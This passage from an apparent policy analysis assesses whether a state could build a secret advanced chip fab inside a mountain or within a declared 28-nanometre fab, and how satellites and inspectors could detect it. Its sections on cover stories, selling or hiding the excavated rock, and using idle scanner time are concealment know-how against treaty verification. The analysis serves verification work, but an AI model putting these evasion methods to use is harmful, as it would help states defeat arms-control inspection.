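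Expanding an underground fab later would be difficult because blasting a new cavern next to a working lithography bay could stop production for months. At Sargans, the builders had to protect a chapel near the entrance from strong vibration, and a chapel can tolerate far more shaking than a scanner. A state would do better to dig all the space at the start, including room for machines it might never be able to buy.

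### Damp and stray chemicals

Rock holds water, and the air in an unheated cavern is often close to saturation. At 14°C, saturated air holds about 12 grams of water per cubic metre, while the air in a cleanroom kept at 22°C and 45 percent relative humidity holds less than 9. If all the fresh air for the example line arrived through damp tunnels, dryers would have to remove roughly 35 tonnes of water a day. Industrial air conditioning routinely handles such loads, and fabs in humid places such as Taiwan remove more water in summer.

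Dripping water and dust from the rock are also manageable. Builders usually drain the rock, line it with a waterproof membrane and build the cleanroom as a separate shell with a gap around it. Filters remove particles as they do in a surface fab.

Gases are more troublesome because particle filters do not stop them. The resists used in DUV lithography rely on an acid that forms where light strikes, and ammonia neutralises that acid. About one part per billion of ammonia in the air can distort the printed lines. New concrete can give off ammonia, and so can the residue of common mining explosives when it meets wet cement. An underground site therefore starts with more ammonia than an open one and is harder to air out. Chemical filters can remove the ammonia, but they must be replaced as they fill up. The builder could also choose other materials, seal the walls and air the cavern for some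 months before the first resist arrives.

Many rocks also release radon, a radioactive gas that collects in badly ventilated spaces. Rock that blocks cosmic rays can therefore be a source of radiation, although Amberg Engineering lists "complete radiation shielding" among the benefits of Sargans. Steady ventilation keeps radon at safe levels for staff, which is another reason the cavern must exchange air with the surface.

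### Air, power and water

Fans recirculate most of the air that passes down through a cleanroom, so this air can stay inside the mountain. Gordon and Ungar give a flow of nearly 100 cubic feet a minute for each square foot of floor, or a downward draught of half a metre a second. Over 8,000 square metres, that would be 4,000 cubic metres a second. Newer fabs can use much less, because the wafers travel in sealed pods and only the small spaces where machines open the pods need the cleanest air.

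An underground fab needs a constant supply of fresh air from the surface. Its machines draw in cleanroom air and discharge it with acid fumes, solvent vapour and the remains of process gases. The fab has to supply slightly more air than they remove, to keep the cleanroom at a higher pressure than its surroundings so that dust does not leak in. A reasonable assumption is 0.01 to 0.02 cubic metres of fresh air a second for each square metre of cleanroom, or 80 to 160 cubic metres a second for the example line. At an air speed of 10 metres a second, that requires an intake shaft 3 to 4.5 metres across and an exhaust shaft of similar size. Large underground mines move several times as much air.

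Power is harder to estimate because fabs differ so much. By Gordon and Ungar's figures, the machinery serving a cleanroom in 1983 had a capacity of more than 0.1 horsepower per square foot, about 100 times the mechanical power of an ordinary commercial building. That comes to about 6 megawatts for 8,000 square metres. A modern line also has process tools with plasma generators, heaters and vacuum pumps, and a single EUV scanner draws more than a megawatt. If everything together draws 2 to 3 kilowatts per square metre, the example line would need 16 to 24 megawatts. That is about a fifth of what 100,000 H100s draw when running, and a cable through a service tunnel could easily carry it.

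Generating the power underground would avoid a visible grid connection but make the heat problem worse. An engine that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity would burn 50 megawatts of fuel to supply 20, so another 30 megawatts of heat would have to leave the mountain along with the exhaust fumes. A fab on grid power would still need some backup generators to keep its fans and safety systems running if the grid fails.

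An advanced fab uses roughly 8 cubic metres of water per wafer, much of it ultrapure water for rinsing. At 100 wafers a day that would be 800 cubic metres, but a lightly used line would need somewhat more because water has to keep moving through the pipes to stay pure. A fair estimate is about 1,000 cubic metres a day, enough for a small town. Reverse osmosis units, ion-exchange columns and ultraviolet lamps can all work in a cavern, and groundwater might supply them. Cheshire and Brown mention fabs that build their own recycling plants and large storage tanks, which would reduce the load on a local supply. But recycling leaves a concentrated waste containing fluoride, metals and polishing grit that has to be removed from the site.

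Nitrogen is the other bulk supply. Zabelinsky says "tremendous amounts" go into purging and dilution, mostly in the subfab. At an assumed 5,000 cubic metres an hour, the example line would use 150 tonnes a day, or seven or eight tanker loads. A fab of this size would normally separate nitrogen from air on site. The main column of a separation plant is often 20 metres tall or more, so it would need a deeper pit than the Sargans cavern offers, or a surface site.

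| Flow for the example line | Rough estimate | Does it have to cross the surface? |
|---|---|---|
| Recirculated air | up to 4,000 m³ a second | No |
| Fresh air in, exhaust out | 80–160 m³ a second each way | Yes |
| Electricity | 16–24 MW | Yes, unless generated inside |
| Heat | 16–24 MW | Yes |
| Process water | 1,000 m³ a day | Waste does; supply may come from groundwater |
| Nitrogen | 5,000 m³ an hour | No, if separated from air inside |

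These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even half as much air and heat would be too much to keep inside.

### Getting rid of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a fab uses ends up as heat. The example line would use 20 megawatts over 8,000 square metres, or 2.5 kilowatts per square metre, which is more than twice the strength of full sunlight. The 14°C that Marchesi praised is the air temperature inside an undisturbed mountain. A working advanced fab would need cooling all year, and the rock would provide almost none of it.

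A standard formula shows why. When the surface of a large body of rock becomes warmer by ΔT and stays warm, the heat that flows into each square metre after a time t is:

heat flow = λ × ΔT ÷ √(π × α × t)

Here λ is the thermal conductivity of the rock, around 3 watts per metre per degree, and α measures how quickly heat spreads through it, around 1.3 millionths of a square metre per second. If the walls warm by 10 degrees, each square metre absorbs about 50 watts after a day but less than 3 watts after a year, because the nearby rock has warmed up. Five caverns of the Sargans size, with around 39,000 square metres of wall, floor and roof, would together absorb 2 megawatts after a day and 0.1 megawatts after a year, which is half a percent of the heat the fab produces. The curve of the walls and moving groundwater would increase the absorption somewhat, but rarely enough to matter.

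The exhaust air could not carry the heat away either. At 120 cubic metres per second, it would have to be almost 140 degrees hotter than the air coming in.

Most fabs on the surface use cooling towers, which evaporate water into a stream of outside air. Removing 20 megawatts of heat this way would evaporate about 700 cubic metres of water a day. The towers would need perhaps 500 cubic metres of air a second, around four times the fresh air for the cleanroom, so putting them inside the mountain would require much larger shafts. Cooling with water from a river or deep lake would take less space. If the water returned 5 degrees warmer, the fab would need about one cubic metre a second, which a pipe less than a metre across can carry. But the mountain would have to be near plenty of cold water, and the fab would still have to discharge the warm water somewhere.

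A fab could store its heat for hours and release it at a convenient moment, but it could hardly store it for weeks. One day's heat would warm about 20,000 cubic metres of water by 20 degrees, and a tank that size would take up nearly two thirds of the main cavern at Sargans.

### Dangerous gases and fire

Chipmaking uses gases that are especially dangerous in an enclosed underground space. Silane, a source of silicon for thin films, can catch fire on contact with air, or collect unburnt and then explode. Arsine and phosphine, which supply the arsenic and phosphorus for transistors, are poisonous at a few parts per million. EUV scanners need a steady flow of hydrogen, which is flammable. Fabs on the surface often keep large containers of silane outdoors, away from other buildings, so that a leak disperses and an explosion has room to expand.

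An underground fab could keep its bulk gases outside and pipe them in, or give them a separate chamber with its own ventilation and blast doors. For the most poisonous gases, suppliers sell cylinders in which a solid absorbs the gas and holds it below atmospheric pressure, so that a leaking valve lets air in before it lets much gas out. Fabs also run gas lines inside a second pipe and fit detectors that automatically shut off the supply. Surface fabs normally take these precautions too, but an underground fab could not rely on the open air as a last resort if they failed.

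Ventilation therefore becomes a safety system. Even nitrogen, which is not toxic, can suffocate people by displacing oxygen. If the exhaust stopped and 5,000 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour spread evenly through five empty Sargans-sized caverns, oxygen would fall from 20.9 percent to 19.5 percent, the usual American minimum for safe work, in a little over two hours. In a working fab, machines would take up part of the space and the gas would spread unevenly, so some rooms would become dangerous much sooner. The fab would need spare exhaust fans on a separate power supply, and valves that cut off the nitrogen if all the fans failed.

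Exhaust is harder to handle underground because it must travel farther to reach the surface. According to Zabelinsky, many by-products settle inside the pipes unless the pipes stay hot, and engineers still do not fully understand how they react after leaving the process chamber. Companies compensate with more equipment, energy and purge gas. A longer pipe needs more heating and has more places for deposits to form, some of them flammable. The sensible layout puts burners and scrubbers close to the tools, so that only treated gas enters the long shaft.

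Fire could be the hardest hazard to plan for. In March 2021 a fire in one plating machine at a Renesas plant in Naka, Japan, burned about 600 square metres of the fab and stopped production for around a month. In a cavern, smoke would fill the spaces people have to escape through, and the cleanroom's fans could spread it in seconds. Staff would need at least two separate ways out, fire doors between caverns, and perhaps sealed refuges like those in mines. Each escape route is another tunnel to dig and possibly another portal to hide. Amberg Engineering says ventilation, supply and escape routes at the Sargans plant required detailed planning, and that plant probably handles far less dangerous gas than an advanced fab would.

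A government that cares little for its workers could accept greater safety risks, but this would save it less than it might expect. Smoke or corrosive gas would also destroy the scanners, which the state might be unable to replace under an agreement.

### What physics rules out

An advanced fab inside a mountain is physically possible, but it could not be sealed. It would have to shed heat at roughly the rate it draws power, and its tools need a constant exchange of air. With more money, a state could move the outlets further away, dilute the exhaust or discharge the heat into a river, but it could not close the outlets.

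Taken one at a time, the other obstacles are matters of expense and engineering skill. Mines have solved ventilation on this scale, and underground power stations house heavy machinery. Existing fabs meet the VC-D and VC-E vibration limits on suspended floors with pumps running beneath them. But the combination is untested, and apparently nobody has run a complete chip process in a cavern, even at 150 nanometres. ESPROS, which had no treaty to evade and no need for secrecy, announced such a plant in 2007 and ten years later gave its mass production to TSMC. That may reflect the economics of a small sensor company more than the difficulty of working underground. Still, a state that built an advanced fab underground would have to learn to run the cavern and the process at the same time, and when yield fell it would not know at first which had caused the problem.

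## Would digging and building an underground fab give it away?

Satellites would probably photograph the building site of an underground fab many times before the first chipmaking machine arrived. Recognising the site as a fab would be harder, because armies, mining companies and power utilities also dig into mountains, and the equipment that sets a fab apart goes in last.

### Survey, road and portals

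Before digging starts, geologists drill boreholes and bring up cores to learn how strong the rock is, where it has faults and how much water it holds. Commercial satellites that resolve details of about 30 centimetres could photograph a drilling rig and the clearing around it. But road builders and miners drill in the same way, so an analyst would have little reason to examine the site further. At this stage, the state's own specialists are a greater risk. ESPROS Photonics had a team of 40 engineers and planners assess the Sargans site, and it is harder to explain why chip engineers are inspecting a mountain than why geologists are.

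The access road is more conspicuous. Loaded lorries need gentle slopes and wide bends, which on a hillside means long cuts through soil and trees. Optical satellites show these as pale lines of bare ground. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, can find them too. Analysts compare the microwave echoes from two passes along nearly the same track, and ground that bulldozers have scraped in between changes far more than undisturbed ground. The method also picks up new quarries, forestry tracks and ploughed fields.

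At each tunnel entrance, crews cut a steep face into the slope, frame the opening in concrete and level a yard for workshops, fans and lorries. They may put a roof over the entrance to hide what goes in, but a road that ends at a roof against a hillside still suggests a tunnel.

### The rock that comes out

Spoil, the rock and earth that builders remove, is very hard to hide, and Sargans gives a rough idea of how much there would be. Amberg Engineering lists the amount excavated there as 50,000, without a unit. The figure is almost certainly in cubic metres, because the main cavern alone measures up to 32,400 cubic metres and 50,000 tonnes of limestone would fill only about 19,000.

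Dividing 50,000 cubic metres of rock by the 2,700 square metres of class 1 cleanroom that Hewett reports gives about 18.5 cubic metres per square metre. At that ratio, a cleanroom of 10,000 square metres would require digging out 185,000 cubic metres. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so the builders would have to move around 280,000 cubic metres, or nearly 19,000 lorry loads of 15 cubic metres. If they worked six days a week for two years, they would move 30 loads a day. Counting empty return trips, a lorry would pass every ten minutes during a ten-hour shift. Piled 10 metres high, the rock would cover about four football pitches.

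If Amberg Engineering's figure is for rock that was already broken, there would be a third fewer of these loads. But there are stronger reasons to think the estimate is too low. *involved*, the magazine of the Swiss technology industry association Swissmem, reports that the ESPROS cleanrooms are only partly in the rock (2023), so some of the 2,700 square metres may have required no digging. The company also has an ordinary-looking concrete headquarters outside, and it leaves most of the wafer processing to other firms.

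Counting caverns gives a higher figure. The example line, with 8,000 square metres of cleanroom, would need about seven caverns the size of the main one at Sargans, including two for utilities. Their total volume would be about 227,000 cubic metres, or 28 cubic metres per square metre of cleanroom, excluding tunnels and shafts.

Analysts can track the spoil heap's growth in optical satellite images, and pairs of images taken from different angles give its height and therefore its volume. They can then estimate how much space the builders have opened up inside the mountain and check that against the cover story. If a state says it is building a two-lane road tunnel one kilometre long, the digging should produce somewhere around 80,000 cubic metres of solid rock, not 200,000.

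Seismometers would probably add little. Builders usually blast large caverns, using roughly a kilogram of explosive per cubic metre, so a single blast might take half a tonne. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Half a tonne of explosive fired at once produces a seismic event of about magnitude 2. Excavation blasts register lower because crews fire the holes a few milliseconds apart. The worldwide network that monitors for nuclear tests can miss events below magnitude 3 or so in many regions. Villagers would hear the blasts, and sensors within a few tens of kilometres could record them, but most of these sensors would belong to the host state, and the records would look much like those from a quarry.

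Some radar satellites can also measure whether the ground has sunk above a tunnel. Engineers estimate the greatest settlement with this formula:

settlement = V × A ÷ (2.5 × i)

Here A is the area of the tunnel's cross-section, V is the fraction of that area lost as the surrounding ground closes in, and i, which sets the width of the dip in the surface, is about half the tunnel's depth. A tunnel 7 metres wide and 30 metres down in clay, with V at 1 percent, lowers the surface by about 10 millimetres. Researchers have mapped this kind of settlement from orbit above London's Crossrail tunnels. An 18-metre-square cavern 90 metres down in hard rock, with V at 0.1 percent, would lower the surface by about 3 millimetres over a dip more than 200 metres wide, though the formula is for soil and is only a guide for rock. Steep slopes, trees and snow could easily mask a change of that size, so a radar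 analyst would do better to look for the road and the spoil heap.

### Lining, shafts and fitting out

Once the caverns are open, crews bolt the rock, spray it with concrete and lay floors. A layer 30 centimetres thick over all the surfaces of seven caverns would take around 16,000 cubic metres of concrete. Delivering it would take around 2,000 mixer loads, unless the builders made it on site. Satellite images that had shown only rock leaving the site would now show bags, silos and steel.

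Ventilation shafts have to reach the surface. Crews can drill them from below so that the rock falls into the tunnels, but the openings still need grilles or small buildings on top. A photograph in Swissmem's magazine shows a ventilation shaft in the open at the foot of the mountain at Sargans.

Air from deep rock stays at much the same temperature all year, so on a winter night it can warm the grille and the ground around a shaft even before the fab runs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) compares the satellites that could detect heat. Landsat 8's thermal images have a resolution of 100 metres. A shaft 4.5 metres wide would fill less than 0.2 percent of one pixel, and if it were 20 degrees warmer than its surroundings, the pixel would warm by only 0.03 degrees. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite, has a resolution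 of 3.5 metres, so the same shaft would fill about one whole pixel, but someone would have to point the satellite at the right hillside on a clear night.

Fitting out is the first stage that could look like a chip fab. The machines arrive in closed lorries, but the site also needs a power supply of around 20 megawatts, water pipes, chemical stores and probably a tall nitrogen plant. The state could put more of this underground by digging out more rock. The state would also need people who can build cleanrooms and install ultrapure pipework, and most of them could probably guess what they were building. If labour scaled with cleanroom area, the example line would take 6 to 8 million work-hours, based on Exyte's figures for a large commercial fab. That is 1,500 to 2,000 people working for two years, in addition to the tunnellers.

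Teague and colleagues, writing about seabed cables, conclude that optical and radar imaging are most powerful during construction, and warn that work finished before monitoring begins might leave nothing distinctive to find. A state digging on land would find it harder to hide finished work, because satellite companies keep their old images. If a mountain later looked suspicious, inspectors could go back through years of photographs of it.

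### Fordow

The closest precedent for a secret high-technology plant inside a mountain is Fordow, near the Iranian city of Qom, where Iran built halls for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The planned main hall was 250 metres long and 13 metres wide, according to *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019), which draws on Iranian documents that Israel seized in Tehran. The rock above the halls is an estimated 80 to 90 metres thick.

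Foreign governments exposed Iran's plant before it had enriched any uranium. According to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*, the United States, Britain and France revealed it on 25 September 2009, and IAEA inspectors visited a month later. Iran had told the agency about it only four days before the announcement. American officials said at the time that they had been watching the site for several years, but did not say publicly how much they had learned from satellites and how much from spies.

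Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, examined commercial overhead images of the work in two reports that autumn. The table combines his observations with the IAEA's findings.

| Date | What images or inspectors showed |
|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | Construction of covered tunnel entrances |
| June 2004 | Two covered entrances and a heap of spoil |
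| March 2005 to June 2006 | Little or no progress |
| June 2007 | Building materials and possible cement storage near the entrances |
| January and September 2009 | Building work on a much larger scale |
| October 2009 | A plant at an advanced stage of construction |

In *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (2009), Brannan used satellite images to narrow the start of construction at the enrichment plant to between June 2006 and June 2007. Iran claimed that construction had begun in the second half of 2007, but the June 2007 image already showed stacks of material.

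They were much worse at showing what the tunnels were for. Brannan's *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed* (2009) suggested that the site had started as an ordinary military tunnel, one of many in Iran, and that the nuclear agency took it over later. This was a reasonable way to explain the long pause in the work. But according to Albright and colleagues, of the same institute, the seized documents show that Iran had planned an enrichment plant there from as early as 2002. If they are right, analysts could see the entrances and the spoil heap in 2004 and still misjudge the site's original purpose in 2009, when they already knew what the finished plant would do. The question is still not entirely settled. Israel Hayom's *The monster in the mountain* (2025) describes Fordow as a missile base that Iran began converting in around 2006 or 2007.

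Fordow was built intermittently over seven years and exposed before it began production, which could give a verifier some comfort. A state planning a secret fab might instead be encouraged that, for several years, nobody outside a few governments knew about the site.

### What the bombing showed

Burial is also meant to protect a plant from attack. Iran's designers included traps in the tunnels to absorb blast and debris from bombs at the entrances. This protection at least partly failed in June 2025. The Wikipedia article *Fordow Uranium Enrichment Plant* records that Iran reported Israeli attacks on the site on 13 and 16 June, and that six American B-2 bombers dropped twelve heavy bunker-busting bombs on it on 22 June. The head of the IAEA at first called the damage likely "very significant" but could not verify it, and later confirmed that it was significant. Two scientists from Brannan's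 institute saw a hole above the enrichment hall in satellite images and judged the plant likely destroyed.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that the bombs were aimed at two ventilation shafts. An underground fab would have the same weakness, since it would also need air shafts. It would also be easier to disable. A shock that left the cavern standing could still knock a scanner out of alignment, and dust or smoke could ruin the cleanroom. Depth would still give some protection, since very few countries have bombs that can reach 80 metres down. But the state could not count on the fab surviving an attack by the United States once the site was known.

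### Why a centrifuge hall is a smaller job

Iran took years to build Fordow, and an advanced fab would be a much bigger undertaking. The hall planned for Fordow has a floor of 3,250 square metres, about 40 percent of the example line's cleanroom. If the hall were 10 metres high, it would have about the same volume as one Sargans cavern, whereas the fab would need around seven such caverns.

One of the Fordow layouts that Albright and colleagues examined has room for about 3,000 centrifuges, in 18 groups of about 168. Even at a generous 100 watts each, they would draw 0.3 megawatts, compared with 16 to 24 for the example line. The uranium gas circulates in sealed pipes, and a plant of that size takes in perhaps ten tonnes a year. A fab would use 1,000 tonnes of water a day and constantly discharge treated exhaust. Fordow could therefore operate with smaller shafts, a modest power line and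 few deliveries, so observers had less to notice once it was running.

Centrifuges were also easier to obtain than a fab's machines. Iran needed a lot of foreign help with them, but its defence ministry's contractors could make most of the key parts, and the plant used thousands of copies of one design. A fab needs 150 to 300 machines of many different types, and only a handful of foreign companies make the most difficult ones. One broken scanner can stop a small fab, while an enrichment plant loses only a little output when a few centrifuges break.

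### Finding a tunnel without knowing its purpose

A new tunnel on a military base is weak evidence of a chip fab, because underground facilities are common. Leaked parts of the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2001 put the number worldwide at more than 10,000, including about 1,400 known or suspected strategic sites (for weapons of mass destruction, ballistic missiles or senior command). There seems to be no public estimate of how often intelligence agencies find a tunnel but cannot work out its purpose.

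Analysts have made mistakes in both directions. In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After long negotiations, an American team visited in May 1999 and found a large, empty tunnel complex that was unsuitable for the reactor officials had feared. For decades, American analysts have also followed a huge underground project at Mount Yamantau in the Urals. Russian officials have described it as a mine, a food store and a shelter, and outsiders still do not know for certain which, if any, is true.

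Even with better satellites, images reveal little about the inside of an underground site. Cotovio and Lendon point out in *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs* that recent images of Fordow show only five tunnels, a large support building and a security perimeter, and that much of what outsiders know about the interior comes from stolen documents. Inspectors could settle most cases within hours if the agreement let them go inside, since no one can clear several hundred chipmaking machines out of a cavern overnight. But the visit to Kumchang-ri took about nine months to arrange, which might be enough time to strip a fab, though the air ducts, drains and scanner foundations would be much harder to remove.

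### Old mines and military tunnels

A state could avoid much of the digging by using an existing underground space, but mine galleries rarely suit a fab because miners follow the ore and dig no wider than they have to. The mountain at Sargans contains about 90 kilometres of galleries from an iron mine that closed in 1966, and water fills the lowest levels, according to PHBern's *St. Galler Rheintal*. Despite the existing galleries, ESPROS blasted a new cavern in the mountain.

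Some limestone and salt mines have broad, flat rooms, and American companies rent out old limestone workings as warehouses. But many of these rooms are only about 5 metres high, and the fab would need more than 15. Deepening 8,000 square metres of floor by 10 metres would still produce 80,000 cubic metres of rock, more than half the amount estimated for a new site using the Sargans ratio. An old mine would help more with explaining the construction work, because it already has a road, a power supply and heaps of rock, so another heap would attract less attention.

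At a military tunnel, the state already controls the perimeter, can keep civilians away and has an excuse to refuse visitors. China also has caverns left over from its cave factories of the 1960s and 1970s. But foreign agencies watch military sites more closely than old mines, and Fordow was discovered even though Iran built it on a Revolutionary Guards base. A tunnel made for missiles or lorries might also be too low for a fab, and enlarging it would produce spoil that the state would have to hide.

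### Selling the rock or adding it to someone else's

A secret builder might sell the rock, as ESPROS did, so that no heap remained, but the size of the local market would limit sales. Kanton St.Gallen (2025) reports that companies in the canton, which includes Sargans, extracted about 712,000 cubic metres of sand, gravel and rock for building in 2024. The 185,000 cubic metres from a 10,000-square-metre fab would be about a quarter of that year's total. Sold over three years, the rock might pass as the output of a new quarry, but other quarries would notice a competitor, and buyers would have records of where their gravel came from. Explosive residues or natural arsenic can also make tunnel rock unfit for sale.

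An underground quarry could explain both the lorries and the caverns. Amberg Engineering's *Schollberg Quarry* describes one in eastern Switzerland that produces more than 200,000 tonnes of rock a year from chambers up to 12 metres wide and 18 metres high. The 185,000 cubic metres of rock excavated for the fab would weigh about 500,000 tonnes, or two and a half years of that quarry's production. The chambers are as high as the main cavern at Sargans and two thirds as wide, so ordinary quarrying would produce suitable halls. The disguise would weaken once the fab was running, because a quarry has no use for ultrapure water or large amounts of nitrogen. Inspectors could also compare the amount of rock sold with the volume of the rooms they were shown.

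Large public works could hide even more. The Gotthard Base Tunnel produced about 28 million tonnes of spoil, and a fab would have added less than 2 percent to that. A metro is a poor place for the fab itself, because it usually runs through soft ground and its trains shake the surroundings. Hydropower is much better cover. The machine hall of a big underground power station can exceed 200,000 cubic metres, about as much as the whole fab would need. A hydropower project would also be a plausible reason for the access tunnels, ventilation shafts, high-voltage lines, guards and supply of cold water. But the project's engineers and contractors would know about any cavern without turbines, and a state could hardly replace all of them with people it trusted.

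Teague and colleagues think an underground data centre, with its construction disguised as civil or mining work, would be an easier way to evade an agreement than an underwater one. They think an ordinary industrial building would be easier still. The same ranking probably holds for fabs, though a fab would benefit less than a data centre from an existing underground space because it needs higher ceilings and far more air.

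### Digging under a factory

A state could also dig beneath a factory that inspectors already know. Deep digging is not unusual for a fab on a cramped site. *Delivering complex fabs with speed and precision* describes a European fab where Exyte put most of the technical infrastructure underground, including chillers, electrical equipment, wastewater treatment and large water stores, though the assistant project director said the company had not seen underground works on this scale in Europe before.

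Adding such a basement to a working fab would be very difficult. The diggers would have to work around the foundations and keep out groundwater, and their vibration could stop the scanners overhead. It would be much simpler to dig the extra level during the factory's original construction. A hidden level of 8,000 square metres, 15 metres high, would add 120,000 cubic metres to the excavation. Satellites could measure the open pit before the builders covered it, and inspectors could compare its depth with the declared plans. Nuclear inspectors call this check design information verification, and it works best when they can visit before the builders pour the floors.

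## Could advanced production hide inside a declared mature-node fab?

A state with a large fab for car and appliance chips could start making AI chips in secret without digging a tunnel or putting up a building. The fab already has a reason to buy wafers, resist and gases, and satellite images would show no change. The state could under-report what its declared machines make, install undeclared machines beside them, or both. Using the existing fab would also save money, because it already has many of the kinds of machine an advanced fab needs. McGuire (2025), an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the US House of Representatives that equipment accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab.

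### What a 28-nanometre line already has

The best cover would be a 28-nanometre fab, because its finest layers already need immersion lithography. An immersion scanner is a deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machine that keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets it print finer features. The tightest wiring at 28 nanometres repeats about every 90 nanometres, which the scanner can print in a single exposure. With multiple patterning, the same type of scanner can make the wiring of a 7-nanometre-class chip, which repeats every 40 nanometres.

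SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips this way. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, SMIC's 7-nanometre lines use immersion scanners of ASML's NXT:2000i class and Nikon's NSR-S631E, and China has no domestic equivalent for volume manufacturing. A 28-nanometre fab may have older scanners that align less precisely. These could still print the patterns, but more chips would fail.

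SMIC had a better starting point than a 28-nanometre fab would. ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026) describes SMIC's route from 14 nanometres as a series of steps called N+1, N+2 and N+3. Transistors at 14 nanometres stand up from the silicon as thin ridges called fins, whereas those at 28 nanometres lie flat. Engineers at a 28-nanometre fab would therefore have to master a new kind of transistor as well as finer patterning. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, says Chinese processors now perform at 7- and 5-nanometre levels, but performance is little guide to how many chips on each wafer work.

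### What the fab would have to add

| Equipment | Why a 28-nanometre line would fall short |
|---|---|
| Etching | Fins and contact holes are narrower and deeper, and their walls must be almost vertical. |
| Atomic-layer deposition | This method builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. Advanced chips need it for the sidewalls used in multiple patterning and for coating fins evenly. |
| Epitaxy | These machines grow new crystal on the ends of each fin. Many 28-nanometre lines have some, but set up for flat transistors. |
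| Metrology | A 28-nanometre layer can be out of place by roughly 8 nanometres. A 7-nanometre layer made in several passes can be out by only about 3. |
| Masks | A 7-nanometre chip made without EUV needs about 80 masks, compared with about 45 at 28 nanometres. |

Multiple patterning accounts for much of the demand for deposition and etching. The fins on a 7-nanometre-class chip repeat about every 30 nanometres, which is too fine for a single round of the sidewall method. The fab prints lines 120 nanometres apart, forms sidewalls to get lines 60 apart, then forms sidewalls on those to reach 30. Each round adds a deposition and at least one etch. Further exposures then cut the lines where the circuit needs gaps.

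If a quarter of the 150 to 300 tools in the minimum line estimated earlier had to be new, the fab would add about 40 to 75 machines. At 20 square metres of cleanroom each, they would occupy 800 to 1,500 square metres, which a large fab could free up by clearing a bay or two. The one-quarter share is a guess, and a fab that also makes image sensors or memory might need fewer new tools.

A Chinese fab could probably buy most of these machines at home. The Standard's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* reports that Chinese toolmakers have narrowed the gap with foreign rivals in etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing, but still trail in advanced lithography and some inspection systems. The scanners, which are the hardest to replace, would already be in the declared fab. Good metrology tools might then be the hardest purchase to hide.

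### How extra passes use up the scanners

An immersion scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time makes about 100,000 exposures a month. The number of finished wafers it can support depends on how often each wafer has to return:

wafers per scanner per month = exposures per month ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

Suppose a 28-nanometre wafer needs 10 immersion exposures and a 7-nanometre wafer needs 35, with older scanners handling the coarser layers. One immersion scanner could then support 10,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres but only about 2,900 at 7. A fab with four of them could process 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres, or about 11,400 if it switched entirely to 7.

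This limits how much a state could hide. The 300 wafers a month used earlier as a baseline would need 10,500 exposures, or 2.6 percent of the four scanners' capacity. Fabs normally have more idle time than that. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). If the example fab were equally busy, its idle scanner time would cover about 720 hidden wafers a month. Beyond that, every hidden wafer would displace three or four legal ones. Making 3,000 hidden wafers a month would cut legal output by about 8,000, which customers would notice.

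The baseline of 300 wafers a month assumed a 5-nanometre-class process and a good yield. At 7 nanometres, matching the baseline's output of 100,000 H100s a year would take 480 to 950 wafers a month, so the idle time on four scanners might or might not be enough. The assumed yield is also optimistic for a secret line. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, mention rumours of poor yields on large AI chips even at SMIC, which makes them openly.

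### The wafer bridge at SMIC

*Fab Whack-A-Mole*, published by SemiAnalysis, also describes what may be a real case of a mature fab helping an advanced one, though the rule at issue was an American export control rather than a treaty. Two adjacent SMIC fabs are joined by a "wafer bridge" with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One was working on advanced AI chips and was on the US Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The other could import most advanced tools freely because it was supposed to run only older processes.

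Patel and colleagues argue that the two buildings work as one fab, but they do not show that any wafer crossed the bridge to use a restricted tool. They ask whether readers believe that the fabs share nothing. The inference is reasonable, because an advanced line short of etching capacity would gain a lot from the machines next door. But chipmakers often connect neighbouring fabs to balance their workloads, and the bridge would look the same if it carried only permitted wafers.

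In another example of this arrangement from the article, Pengjin, an unlisted start-up, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker on the list. The article adds that a company can have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them into any fab later. It recommends treating all fabs in China as interchangeable and repeating checks long after installation. A treaty inspectorate could similarly treat connected buildings as one site and ask to monitor every link between them.

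On 2 December 2024, five weeks after the article appeared, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) placed special restrictions on foreign-made goods going to 16 listed organisations. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) names certain SMIC affiliates and PXW among the companies the new rules target. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* called the rules a powerful combination, but Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, suggested that Chinese stockpiling might already have made them partly obsolete.

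In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change that November, after about six weeks. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that the rule would depend on ownership rather than control, so it could fail to cover a friendly neighbouring company in which no listed company holds a large stake.

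The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go further. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that it would shift controls from individual fabs towards whole companies and their affiliates, to stop five Chinese firms from buying tools for older plants and moving them to advanced ones. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the bill has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

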